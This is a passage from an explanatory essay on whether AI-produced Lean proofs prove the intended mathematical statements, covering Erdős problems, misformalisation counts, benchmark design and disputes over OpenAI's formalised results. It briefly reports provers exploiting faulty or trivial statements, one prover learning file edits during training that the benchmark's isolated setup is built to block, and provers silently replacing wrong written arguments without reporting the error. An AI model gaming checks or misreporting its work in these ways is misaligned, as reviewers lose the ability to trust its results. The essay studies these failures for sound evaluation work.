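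Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, had taken the formal statement from the collection, so the prover was not the source of the easier conjecture. It was misleading to announce the result as the solution of a problem open for 30 years, but the people who did so could cite Erdős's own words.

### Problem 728: a missing upper bound

Problem 728 comes from a paper that Erdős published with three co-authors in 1975. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and asks how far a + b can exceed n. An early version in Formal Conjectures asked whether, for all positive numbers ε and C, there are a, b and n, with n positive, such that

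- a > εn and b > εn,
- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and
- a + b > n + C log n.

With ε = 1/2 and C = 10, one can take n = 1, a = 2 and b = 3. Both a and b are greater than 1/2, and 2!·3! = 12 divides 1!·4! = 24. Because log 1 = 0, the last condition requires only that 5 be greater than 1, whatever the value of C.

The same trick works for every ε. Again with n = 1, let a be any whole number that is at least 3 and greater than ε, and let b = a! − 1. Then a!·b! = a!·(a! − 1)! = (a!)!. This divides (a + b − 1)! = (a! + a − 2)!, because a! + a − 2 is larger than a!. The literal formal statement therefore has a three-line proof. The AlphaProof team pointed out a similar family of solutions with very large a and b.

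The corrected version adds an upper bound, requiring a + b − n to lie strictly between C log n and C′ log n, for any choice of constants C < C′. If n = 1, both bounds are 0, so nothing lies between them. For large n, the upper bound also stops a and b from being huge. Since b is greater than εn, a must be less than (1 − ε)n + C′ log n, and the same holds for b. The correction also restricts the question to small ε. With ε = 1 and C′ = 1, a + b − n would have to be greater than n and less than log n, which is impossible. According to the note in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, Bloom's website still showed the trivial version.

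According to Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, based on an ordinary-language argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording on the website was vague at the time. The proof settled one reading of it, and forum members on the site agreed to call this a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had by then identified as the real problem. It could, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.

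The theorem states that for any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many triples (a, b, n) satisfy the divisibility condition, with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that a + b − n = k. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m". This is always true for k = 1, and the difficulty is to let k grow in proportion to log n. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that produce too few carries in some relevant base, or that lie just below a multiple of an unusually high power of a prime. For large M these can't be all the values, so some m works.

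Unlike the n = 1 solution, this result isn't trivial, but it isn't deep either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists Problem 728 among the open but minor problems that were solved with known methods. Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work used similar ideas, told the forum a few days later that a modification of his argument should give a similar theorem.

The history supports the view that the question was at fault. Trivial solutions of the literal statement drew attention to the missing bound, people supplied it, and the same AI systems then proved the corrected version. A prover that had refused to work on the faulty statement would have been less useful. But someone could have announced either of the two proofs of January 2026 as "a proof of Problem 728", and only people familiar with the subject could tell that the first was incomplete. *From Solvers to Research*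 (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reports of AI-assisted results record the exact target statement, the human interventions and the history of reviews. In this case such a record shows that people chose the final target between the first proof and the second.

### Problem 978: conditions added one by one

The faulty wording made it too easy to answer yes in the first two cases, but too easy to answer no in Problem 978. That problem concerns an irreducible polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients, meaning one that can't be factored into simpler polynomials. A number is m-power-free if no mth power greater than 1 divides it. Erdős proved in 1953 that if k is greater than 2 and not a power of two, f(n) is (k − 1)-power-free for infinitely many n. As first listed, the problem read simply, "Are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k-2)-power-free?"

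*Formal Conjectures* reports that several attempts to formalise this question led to a new version with three added conditions: k is greater than 3, k isn't a power of two, and for every prime p some value f(n) isn't divisible by the (k − 2)th power of p. The paper doesn't work through these conditions, but short examples show why two of them are necessary.

If k = 3, then k − 2 = 1, and a number is 1-power-free only if no whole number greater than 1 divides it. So f(n) would have to be 1 or −1, which happens for only finitely many n when f is cubic. The answer to the original question is therefore no for every cubic polynomial. A prover could have used this case to refute the literal statement, but the proof would have told us nothing about the intended problem.

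The third condition excludes polynomials such as

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial is irreducible and has degree 5, so the question is whether its values are often 3-power-free. But the product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, so f(n) is always a multiple of 8 = 2³ and is never 3-power-free.

Erdős's theorem for k − 1 didn't need this condition. If the coefficients of f have no common factor, any number that divides every value of f must also divide k!. The factorial k! contains fewer than k − 1 factors of each prime, except when k is a power of two, when it contains exactly k − 1 factors of 2. Excluding powers of two was therefore enough for the theorem. It isn't enough for k − 2. When k = 5, for example, k − 2 is 3, and 5! = 120 contains three factors of 2. Copying the theorem's hypotheses into the question, which looks like a natural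 extension of the theorem, therefore produces a false statement.

The assumption about common factors is easy to miss because Erdős's paper, *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (1953), states it only once, in the opening sentence, for the whole paper. Without it, 8n⁵ + 16 would be another counterexample, since all its values are multiples of 8. In Lean, a hypothesis that f is irreducible over the whole numbers already rules this polynomial out, because 8 counts as a nontrivial factor.

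The condition that k isn't a power of two may be too strict. The original problem also asks, as a special case, whether n⁴ + 2 has infinitely many values that aren't divisible by any square greater than 1. This polynomial has degree 4, a power of two, so the revised general question doesn't cover it. Yet it meets the condition on primes, because its value at n = 0 is 2, which isn't divisible by the square of any prime. In Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, one of the theorems about k − 1 replaces the power-of-two condition with the requirement that no prime has a (k − 1)th power that divides every value. A similar change might fix the question about k − 2 without excluding its best-known example.

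### How often the original is at fault

These three cases are memorable, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens. *Formal Conjectures* is a better guide because its maintainers sorted 291 corrected misformalisations by cause. (The 511 corrections mentioned earlier come from a different count.) At the *translation* level, the original statement was accurate and explicit, but the formal statement was wrong. At the *underspecified* level, the original was accurate but left out details that specialists would supply. At the *source* level, the original wasn't what its author intended.

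| Level | Type of error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Translation | Semantic: overlooks how Lean represents something | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation: changes or omits part of the text | 140 | 48% |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | 8% |
| Source | Reporting error as a statement is repeated | 15 | 5% |
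| Source | Mathematical error | 1 | 0.3% |

The two largest types, misrepresentation and semantic errors, belong to the translation level. A typical semantic error, which the original wording did not cause, occurred in a definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition.

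A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green depends on an implicit convention. Let A and B be sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Must some sum of a member of A and a member of B be composite, that is, greater than 1 and not prime? Green was asking about large N. Taken literally, the statement fails at N = 1, where both sets contain only 1 and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

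Problem 918 illustrates a reporting error. One of its sources requires that certain parts of an infinite graph need *at most* countably many colours to give connected points different colours. Another source omits "at most". With that wording, no graph can qualify if parts may be formed by deleting connections, because a part with no connections needs only one colour. The maintainers clarified the wording after AlphaProof and people on Bloom's website had found trivial solutions. The only mathematical error in the table is Problem 728.

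Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases (87 per cent), and the other two levels together account for the remaining 39. Badly stated questions therefore explain far fewer misformalisations than mistranslation does, even though nearly half of the collection comes from Erdős, whose questions are notorious for unstated assumptions.

The count probably misses some faulty originals, because it includes only errors that somebody found and corrected. A Lean expert can often find a translation error by comparing the formal statement with the text, whereas finding a fault in the text itself may require a specialist in the field or a search through old papers. Some of the maintainers' classifications are also debatable. In Problem 128, the website had "subgraph" where Erdős's paper had "induced subgraph". The maintainers class this as an implicit convention, but acknowledge that it could count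 as a reporting error.

AlphaProof helps find errors by regularly trying to prove and refute statements in the collection. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalisations. Any claimed solution of an open conjecture triggers a manual review. Bloom often adjusts the wording on his website when the maintainers find a problem with it, so finding a formalisation error can lead to a clearer question on the site. The maintainers also ask contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition. Having to prove that an odd-coefficient polynomial exists, for example, would have exposed the faulty definition immediately.

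A later audit of 100 statements in a frozen test set found that 14 were still unfaithful after such checks. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. The set contains problems with known solutions, textbook exercises and simple tests, so the share of unfaithful statements may be higher among open problems, which have no known proof to compare with the statement.

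### Seven hundred Erdős problems in ordinary language

The largest study of answers to the wrong question is Feng, Trinh and colleagues' *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They gave 700 problems marked "open" on Bloom's website to Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary language, without a proof assistant, and a component of the agent checked them in the same way. The checking left 212 possible solutions for mathematicians to grade.

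The graders marked 12 of the 212 solutions as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50, about four in five, relied on a reading he did not intend, which often made the problem trivial. Feng and colleagues call these 50 solutions "mathematically vacuous", using "vacuous" in a broader sense than its meaning in logic.

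A system can therefore miss the point of a question even without a formal checker, whenever somebody scores its answer against the question's wording. Nobody in this study translated anything into Lean, so the kind of translation error that dominates the Formal Conjectures count couldn't occur.

However, only some of the 50 answers came from slips or omissions in Erdős's papers or on the website. More often, a technical term had several legitimate meanings. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Aletheia had not received those explanations. For example, it confused two operations called convolution. One combines the values of two functions over pairs of numbers that add up to n, and the other over pairs that multiply to n. A human reader of the website could have looked up the right meaning. The people who prepared the prompts were partly responsible for this failure, and it isn't evidence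 that Erdős's questions are unanswerable as written.

The figure of four in five also doesn't mean that four in five questions were defective, because the system is much more likely to solve an easy reading than a hard problem. Suppose that 70 of the 700 problems had an easy unintended reading, and that the system solved 70 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the other 630. It would then return 49 correct answers to unintended questions and about 13 to intended ones, almost exactly the observed split, even though nine in ten questions were sound. Provers that filter formal statements produce the same distortion in finished formalisations.

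Formal proof would have helped with a different part of the grading. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), a thread Asher started on the Lean community's forum, Joseph Myers pointed out that a system able to formalise its own work could separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones, but would be much less help in deciding whether the correct ones were interesting. Barreto, who took part in the study, wrote there that he had pushed for autoformalisation. The team decided against it because of the effort of checking that the statements were right.

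### Whether the system should have noticed

The objection to this defence of AI systems is that a competent mathematician who found that n = 1 settles a problem from a paper by four well-known mathematicians would suspect a missing condition and mention it. An answer this trivial is evidence that the question was misstated. Aletheia wrote in ordinary language and could have added such a warning, whereas a prover that returns only a Lean proof has no obvious place for one.

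A trivial solution is some evidence that a question was badly stated, but it is not conclusive, because some Erdős problems really are easy. Aletheia found a simple counterexample to Problem 397, which turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that it was an Erdős problem. A system that treated every short solution as proof of a faulty question would have dismissed both results.

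The system also should not quietly answer the question it thinks the author meant. If it guesses wrongly, it has replaced the theorem with a different one, and the reader may not find out. It should instead answer the literal question, state how it read the question, and add that the answer seems too easy. This takes a sentence or two and lets someone who knows the subject decide which question was intended.

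Reporting a flaw in a problem can itself be a result. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the correction of a misprint in Problem 1041 among the outcomes of their work on Erdős problems with the model. The trivial solutions to Problem 728 were also valuable, once people recognised them as trivial, because they revealed a flaw in the problem's statement.

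Some flaws would escape this test. Problem 75 asks about an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colours although its finite parts are, in a certain sense, sparse. Aletheia gave a correct, nontrivial solution based on a theorem from 2020. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that the question on the website wasn't the intended one. The website had accurately copied it from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it, although he had stated it correctly in two other papers. In a stronger version of the problem, the missing condition limited the number of points in the graph. The length and difficulty of Aletheia's solution would not have made a reader suspicious, and finding the error required knowing the other papers or asking someone who knew them.

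## Whether a vetted final statement is enough

People could write and check the final formal statement and its definitions before the AI system starts, and let the system change only the proof, as in plain theorem proving. This would prevent many of the substitutions described so far because the system couldn't swap in an easier theorem, although people could still misformalise the statement.

Vetting the final statement is enough for the theorem itself. But developers now often publish a formal proof together with a long paper, and readers may take the kernel's check of one theorem as a check of the whole paper.

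### A benchmark with fixed statements

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) applies the rule to 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from the Erdős Problems website for their interest and difficulty. The Lean statements for 50 of them came from *Formal Conjectures*. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each of these with the original problem.

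To solve a task, a system must prove either the conjecture or its negation. It works in an isolated computing environment, and only its Lean source moves to a second environment, which has a clean copy of Lean. There, `comparator` checks the source against the trusted statement. This setup is designed to block tricks like the file edits that LongCat-Flash-Prover learned during training.

Choosing the final statement involves decisions that no checker can make. When one of Erdős's problems contained several questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier project that attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures collection. An AI agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously settled only four of those problems. Problem 741, for example, asks about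 the "density" of a set, which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. Although the agent couldn't alter any of the statements, whether it had solved Problem 741 depended on what "density" meant.

A strong prover will also tend to find the faulty statements on a fixed list before it solves the hard problems. In the audit of 100 statements in the previous section, seven were either impossible to prove or weaker than intended. At that rate, about five of the 68 conjectures would have a loophole, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five, two within the benchmark's budget of $300 per problem and three in additional attempts. However, Bloom has since written an exposition of each of the five arguments, and would probably have noticed if one had exploited a faulty statement. GPT-6 Astra also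 made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, which would be surprising if many of them had easy loopholes.

### Navier–Stokes and a public statement

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This resolved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof.

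OpenAI used a formal statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*. The collection's maintainers report that OpenAI adapted only the imports, attributes, namespace and notation, none of which changes the mathematics. The model therefore could not shape the statement to suit its proof. The collection also supplied the formal statements for two other results announced in 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution of the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. In both cases, people confirmed an informal announcement by proving a statement that was already public.

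Readers still have to know which theorem the statement expresses. The official problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two assert that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid, one for fluid filling all of space and one for flows that repeat periodically. The other two assert that smooth solutions can break down, and they allow an outside force. OpenAI proved these two for the equations with a force. This meets the official terms, but someone who hears only that "Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up" might think the theorem covers a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI's companion result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, involves no outside force.

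The theorem is settled once it has a public statement, an accepted proof and no added axioms. Bastounis and colleagues agree, and their criticism is about how the Lean proof relates to the paper.

### An estimate with one more derivative

Their first example is Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. Take a smooth function F of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeats periodically in both and averages to zero. The lemma is about the function φ that also averages to zero and solves the equation

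(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F.

The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs one more derivative of F, up to order m + 5.

To see where these numbers come from, write F as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k = (k₁, k₂), a pair of whole numbers, and a coefficient that gives its strength. Three facts determine the calculation:

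- Solving the equation divides each coefficient by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be as small as about 1/|k|, so the division can enlarge a coefficient by a factor of about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives enlarges a coefficient by a factor of up to about |k|ᵐ.
- If the derivatives of F up to order r are bounded, its coefficients are no larger than a constant times 1/|k|ʳ.

With r = m + 4, each wave contributes at most about |k|ᵐ⁺¹/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies of size about s is proportional to s, so the total is at most about the sum of s × 1/s³ = 1/s² over s = 1, 2, 3, …, which is finite. With r = m + 5, as in the Lean code, the terms shrink like 1/s³, so the total is also finite. With r = m + 3, they would shrink like 1/s, whose sum is infinite. This argument therefore needs at least four extra derivatives.

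The Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's lemma because it reaches the same kind of conclusion from a stronger assumption about F. In this case, the mismatch doesn't point to a mistake in the paper, whose version is also correct. The only step left to justify is that (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ can't be much smaller than 1/|k|. Multiplying it by k₂ − (√2 + 1)k₁ gives the integer (k₂ − k₁)² − 2k₁², which is zero only when k₁ and k₂ are both zero, because √2 is irrational. For any other k, the product is therefore at least 1 in absolute value. Since the second factor is at most a constant times |k|, the first is at least a constant divided by |k|.

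### A different bound with a different proof

The second example, inequality (10.19), belongs to a proof that two solutions of the equations must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. The proof multiplies w by a cutoff, a smooth function that is 1 near the origin and falls to 0 at a distance proportional to R. This creates an extra term that involves π in the region where the cutoff falls, and the inequality limits its size. Let B_R measure how large w is within the cutoff and A_R how steeply it varies there. Apart from constant factors, the two versions of the bound are:

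- **Paper.** (1/R) × [(B_R + 1) × B_R^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) × B_R^(3/4)]
- **Lean.** (B_R^(1/2) + 1) × (A_R/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) × B_R^(3/4)

Multiplying out the paper's final term gives the final term of the Lean bound. The first terms differ because only the Lean bound contains A_R. Bastounis and colleagues describe the two bounds as hard to compare because neither obviously implies the other.

The proofs differ too. Both recover the pressure from the velocities with Riesz transforms, operations that multiply each wave in a function by a number that depends only on the wave's direction. The paper cites a standard theorem about how these operations affect a class of functions called L^(3/2). The Lean proof uses only the corresponding fact about square-integrable functions, which is much easier to prove, but this requires an extra derivative, which is how A_R enters the bound. One possible reason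 for the difference is that Mathlib lacked the theorem the paper cites. Adamczewski and Bloom mention missing background results as a common obstacle for AI provers.

The two bounds may nevertheless be equally useful. An earlier inequality in the paper limits B_R in terms of A_R. If it takes the usual form, in which B_R is at most a constant times A_R + 1/R, then the first term of either bound is at most a constant times A_R^(3/2)/R whenever A_R is at least 1. The Lean version is also slightly stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's holds only at almost every time.

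These two examples don't indicate how many other estimates differ. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each example, saying they suspected a mistranslation, and it reported the discrepancy after about three minutes. Checking the answers by hand took much longer. They expect more mismatches in this proof and in the Euler proof, which they have examined only briefly. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of formal proofs in which the Navier–Stokes and Euler project alone has 48,626 definitions, theorems and other declarations, so a full comparison would be a large task.

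### When the written argument is wrong

In both Navier–Stokes examples, the paper may well be right. In the cubic polynomial example discussed earlier, the written proof was wrong, but ChatGPT-6 turned it into a correct Lean proof. The written proof contained two mistakes that cancel out. It factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. It then claimed that both factors are non-negative for x ≥ −1, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. A faithful translation would have failed at the factorisation, which would have shown the user that the argument was wrong.

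Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how such systems work. The system starts from a fixed formal statement and a written argument, and it revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one. A fixed statement doesn't prevent this, and a more capable prover will be better at repairing a faulty argument without reporting the error.

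More than one chatbot behaves this way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* changed a value, a symbol or a step in written proofs and tested seven models on the results. A faithful translation would have included the change, but the models mostly failed to reproduce it. The problems came from two collections of school and competition mathematics, where a model can often work out what the original proof must have been. Models may find it harder to replace a research paper's argument, but OpenAI's Lean proof replaced one for inequality (10.19).

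The Navier–Stokes paper therefore needs the same refereeing as any other. This is no reason to doubt the theorem or to think the paper contains an error, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the correctness of the written proof.

OpenAI's repository describes the code as "formalizations of the results presented in" the two papers. A reader could reasonably assume that this includes Lemma 8.6, which is one of those results, though OpenAI could reply that formalising results needn't include formalising the papers' proofs. Whether the code covers the lemmas and proofs matters to mathematicians who want to understand why the theorem is true or to use one of its lemmas elsewhere. Anyone who cites the paper's pressure bound, for instance, is relying on the written proof alone.

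The rule is also hard to apply when a project has no single final theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations. Members of the Lean community soon objected. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which Meta reported that the AI had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements. McCarthy couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material and found that the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. In a textbook every definition and theorem is a target, so people would have to write or check thousands of statements before the AI could start.

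### Papers that claim more than the checked theorem

A paper can also contain claims that have no formal counterpart. One conjecture that GPT-6 Astra resolved is about infinite graphs that are almost bipartite, meaning that two colours are almost enough to give connected points different colours. In such a graph, one can make any n points and their connections bipartite by deleting at most f(n) connections, where f(n) grows without limit but may do so very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly f grows, some of these graphs need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for some f, three colours are always enough.

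Adamczewski and Bloom distinguish this theorem from a stronger one. The Lean kernel has checked only that a suitable f exists. The argument appears to work when f(n) is about log n/log log n, but the formal statement doesn't mention any particular function, so the stronger claim rests on Bloom's reading of the proof.

The gap is much larger in OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An exotic four-dimensional sphere is a space that one can match with the standard sphere continuously in both directions, but never smoothly in both directions. The conjecture is that no such space exists. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers by an internal model, about 465 pages in total, and a Lean proof that the conjecture is false.

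GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) compares the formal theorem with the papers. The theorem provides only one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's release note excludes several further claims from the theorem, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres and that a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant has a certain exact value. 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the Lean proof also doesn't cover the papers' claims about how to assemble the spheres from simple pieces.

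The lead paper's own proof is also uncertified. It distinguishes its spheres from the standard one with Khovanov homology, a theory that assigns algebraic objects to knots. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. Morrison, who helped to define the algebraic objects the lead paper relies on, called lasagna modules, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the Khovanov argument might be nonsense because it has no Lean proof yet, and started a public project to formalise it. The Lean theorem establishes that exotic spheres exist, but not that Khovanov homology can detect them or that the lead paper's spheres are exotic.

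Reports on the release's status can seem contradictory. 杨 writes that OpenAI had not run Lean or `comparator` when it added the files to its repository. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) notes that the repository lists the formalisation's review status as "unchecked". But GeekRadar cites a separate public build in which Lean accepted the central theorem, using only the standard axioms. This build shows that the proof is complete, but not that the formal statement is faithful. Faithfulness matters here because an earlier formal version of the conjecture omitted the Hausdorff condition and so allowed an easy refutation. A proof that has to count monopoles is unlikely to depend on a loophole of that kind, but a topologist can confirm this only by reading the statement and its definitions.

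### A table of claims and formal counterparts

Authors can remove much of this uncertainty by listing what they have formalised, as Mghirbi and Douglas (2026) do in an appendix to *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic*. They study group algebras, which consist of finite sums of elements of a group, with coefficients from a number system such as the whole numbers modulo a prime p. One of Kaplansky's conjectures is that if ab = 1 in such an algebra, then ba = 1. Mghirbi and Douglas prove that for every prime p this conjecture fails for some group in a class that mathematicians had thought well behaved.

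Their table has 22 rows. Each matches one or more results in the paper with the Lean declarations that prove them and describes any difference. Twelve rows are marked "as stated". The others include several of the discrepancies that auditors usually have to find for themselves. The selection below adds one claim that the authors list separately as not formalised:

| Claim in the paper | What the Lean code proves |
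|---|---|
| Main Theorem | The claim as stated |
| Lemma 2.3 | The claim with an added assumption about the group algebra |
| Theorem B | A bound on a related length in place of a bound on area |
| Corollary 5.4 | One example at one size, instead of examples at all large sizes |
| Theorem C | The claim without one of its three elements and without its last sentence |
| Theorem A, on how often random groups have a property | Not formalised |

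Lemma 2.3 has an added hypothesis, as does the AI agents' version of Theorem 514A in the numerical analysis textbook, but Mghirbi and Douglas tell the reader about theirs. A similar table for the Navier–Stokes paper could have listed Lemma 8.6 with the note "five extra derivatives instead of four", which would have disclosed the discrepancy that Bastounis and colleagues found.

The kernel doesn't check such a table, so readers must trust the authors or compare the rows themselves. The table also compares only statements, so a row marked "as stated" may still have a Lean proof that differs from the written one. Whether the statements really match depends on the definitions they use. Mghirbi and Douglas copied their definitions of the main geometric terms from files that OpenAI had published for its own theorems, and they acknowledge that readers still have to trust that these definitions mean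 what the paper means. Borrowing definitions makes it harder to tailor them to a new proof, but any mistake in them will affect every result that reuses them.

Ilin describes Lean Pool, an archive that AI agents maintain, which holds 211 formalisation projects with 837 registered main results. Each project needs a card that states its main results in ordinary language, and the formal statements must match the advertised contribution. A language model has reviewed many submissions for mismatches, but nobody has independently measured how accurate its reviews are.

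### The Connes rigidity dispute

People who say a formal proof proves the wrong statement can also be mistaken. A dispute of this kind followed OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August 2026, which included a disproof of a conjecture Alain Connes published in 1982.

Every countable group has a group von Neumann algebra, which is an algebra of operators built from the group. Different groups can have the same algebra, so the algebra usually doesn't determine the group. Connes conjectured that it does if every element of the group except the identity has infinitely many conjugates and the group has property (T), a strong form of rigidity. A counterexample is therefore two groups with the same algebra but different structures, at least one of which meets both conditions.

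A small example with the two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 shows the idea behind OpenAI's counterexample. One can add these numbers with or without carrying. Without carrying, any number added to itself gives 00. With carrying, and ignoring any third digit, 01 + 01 = 10, so it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. The two kinds of addition give different groups with the same von Neumann algebra, because the von Neumann algebra of any commutative group with four elements is just the algebra of functions on four points.

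Zhou (2026), in *ICC Property (T) Groups Without W*-Superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI's construction extends this idea. It takes two infinite commutative groups, one with elements of order four and one without, and combines each with the same third group, which acts on it. The third group's only element of finite order is the identity, so all elements of finite order in each combined group come from the commutative part. Only one combined group has elements of order four, so the two aren't isomorphic, although their algebras are.

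In September, Nielsen alleged in a paper that the groups in OpenAI's Lean code did not fit the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract on the social network Mathstodon on 13 September. According to the abstract, a search through 37,000 lines of Lean code found "two independent paths to failure", and the conjecture remains open. Nielsen also reports formalising both objections in Lean, with no errors and no `sorry`.

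This is a legitimate kind of objection. If the groups in the code lacked property (T), for instance, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof that was irrelevant to Connes's conjecture. But the same doubt applies to Nielsen's own code. It compiles without errors or `sorry`, so Nielsen proved some formal statements, but those statements may not describe OpenAI's groups or matter to the conjecture. If Lean is consistent, it can't accept both a faithful disproof of the conjecture and a faithful proof that the disproof fails. If it accepts both files, at least one must contain a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. To find out which, someone has to read the final theorems and their definitions, but not all 37,000 lines.

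Nielsen's conclusion is wrong even if none of OpenAI's code is relevant to the original conjecture, because Zhou refuted that conjecture independently. Zhou worked with GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's construction keeps the same commutative group and the same group acting on it, and changes only the action. Zhou proves that the two resulting groups meet both of Connes's conditions and aren't isomorphic, although their algebras are.

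It is less clear whether Nielsen was right about the code. Zhou, a specialist, describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions and treats them as a valid counterexample. This counts against the accusation, but it is a view of the mathematical construction, not an audit of the Lean definitions. No specialist appears to have published a judgement on Nielsen's specific objections.

The conjecture's name can also cause confusion. After 1982, mathematicians discovered many more groups with property (T) and came to regard Connes's original conjecture as too broad. Cyril Houdayer later formulated a narrower version about higher-rank lattices, a class of groups closely tied to geometry. Neither counterexample affects that version, because both use groups with a large commutative normal subgroup, which these lattices can't have. Someone who writes that "Connes's rigidity conjecture is open" may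 therefore be right if they mean Houdayer's version, but not if they mean the original.

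## Whether faithfulness can be checked by machine

A person can read one final theorem and its definitions, but a translated textbook may contain thousands of statements, so developers use automatic checks to decide which translations to keep. Each check tests a property related to faithfulness that a computer can check, and each misses different errors.

### Six checks on one statement

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give an example from a textbook, which states that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if G contains AB whenever it contains A and B, and A⁻¹ whenever it contains A. An AI agent built on GPT-5.2 translated this into Lean almost word for word, and the resulting Lean statement is false.

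The error comes from how Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix. In ordinary mathematics only some matrices have an inverse, so "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in G is invertible. Mathlib defines an inverse for every matrix and sets it to 0 when the matrix isn't invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis, since 0 · 0 = 0 and 0⁻¹ = 0 in Mathlib, but it doesn't contain the identity.

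A hypothetical second version has the opposite fault of being weaker than the original theorem. It excludes the zero matrix by requiring every matrix in G to have determinant 1. This makes the theorem true and easy to prove, but it no longer covers groups such as the one consisting of the 1 × 1 matrices 1 and −1. The table shows the results of six kinds of check on the two versions.

| Check | How it works | Invertibility missing | Determinant 1 required |
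|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic judge | A language model compares the Lean code with the text | One judge catches it, another doesn't | Probably catches it |
| Back-translation | A model puts the Lean code into English and compares the result with the text | Probably misses it | Catches it |
| Equivalence | A prover tries to derive the statement from a trusted formal version, and the reverse | Catches it | Catches it only if each proof has to use its starting statement |
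| Refutation | A prover tries to prove the negation | Catches it | Misses it |
| Known cases | Someone tries examples with a known answer | Catches it with G = {0} | Catches it with G = {1, −1} |
| Agreement | Several judges must all accept the statement | Catches it | Depends on the judges |

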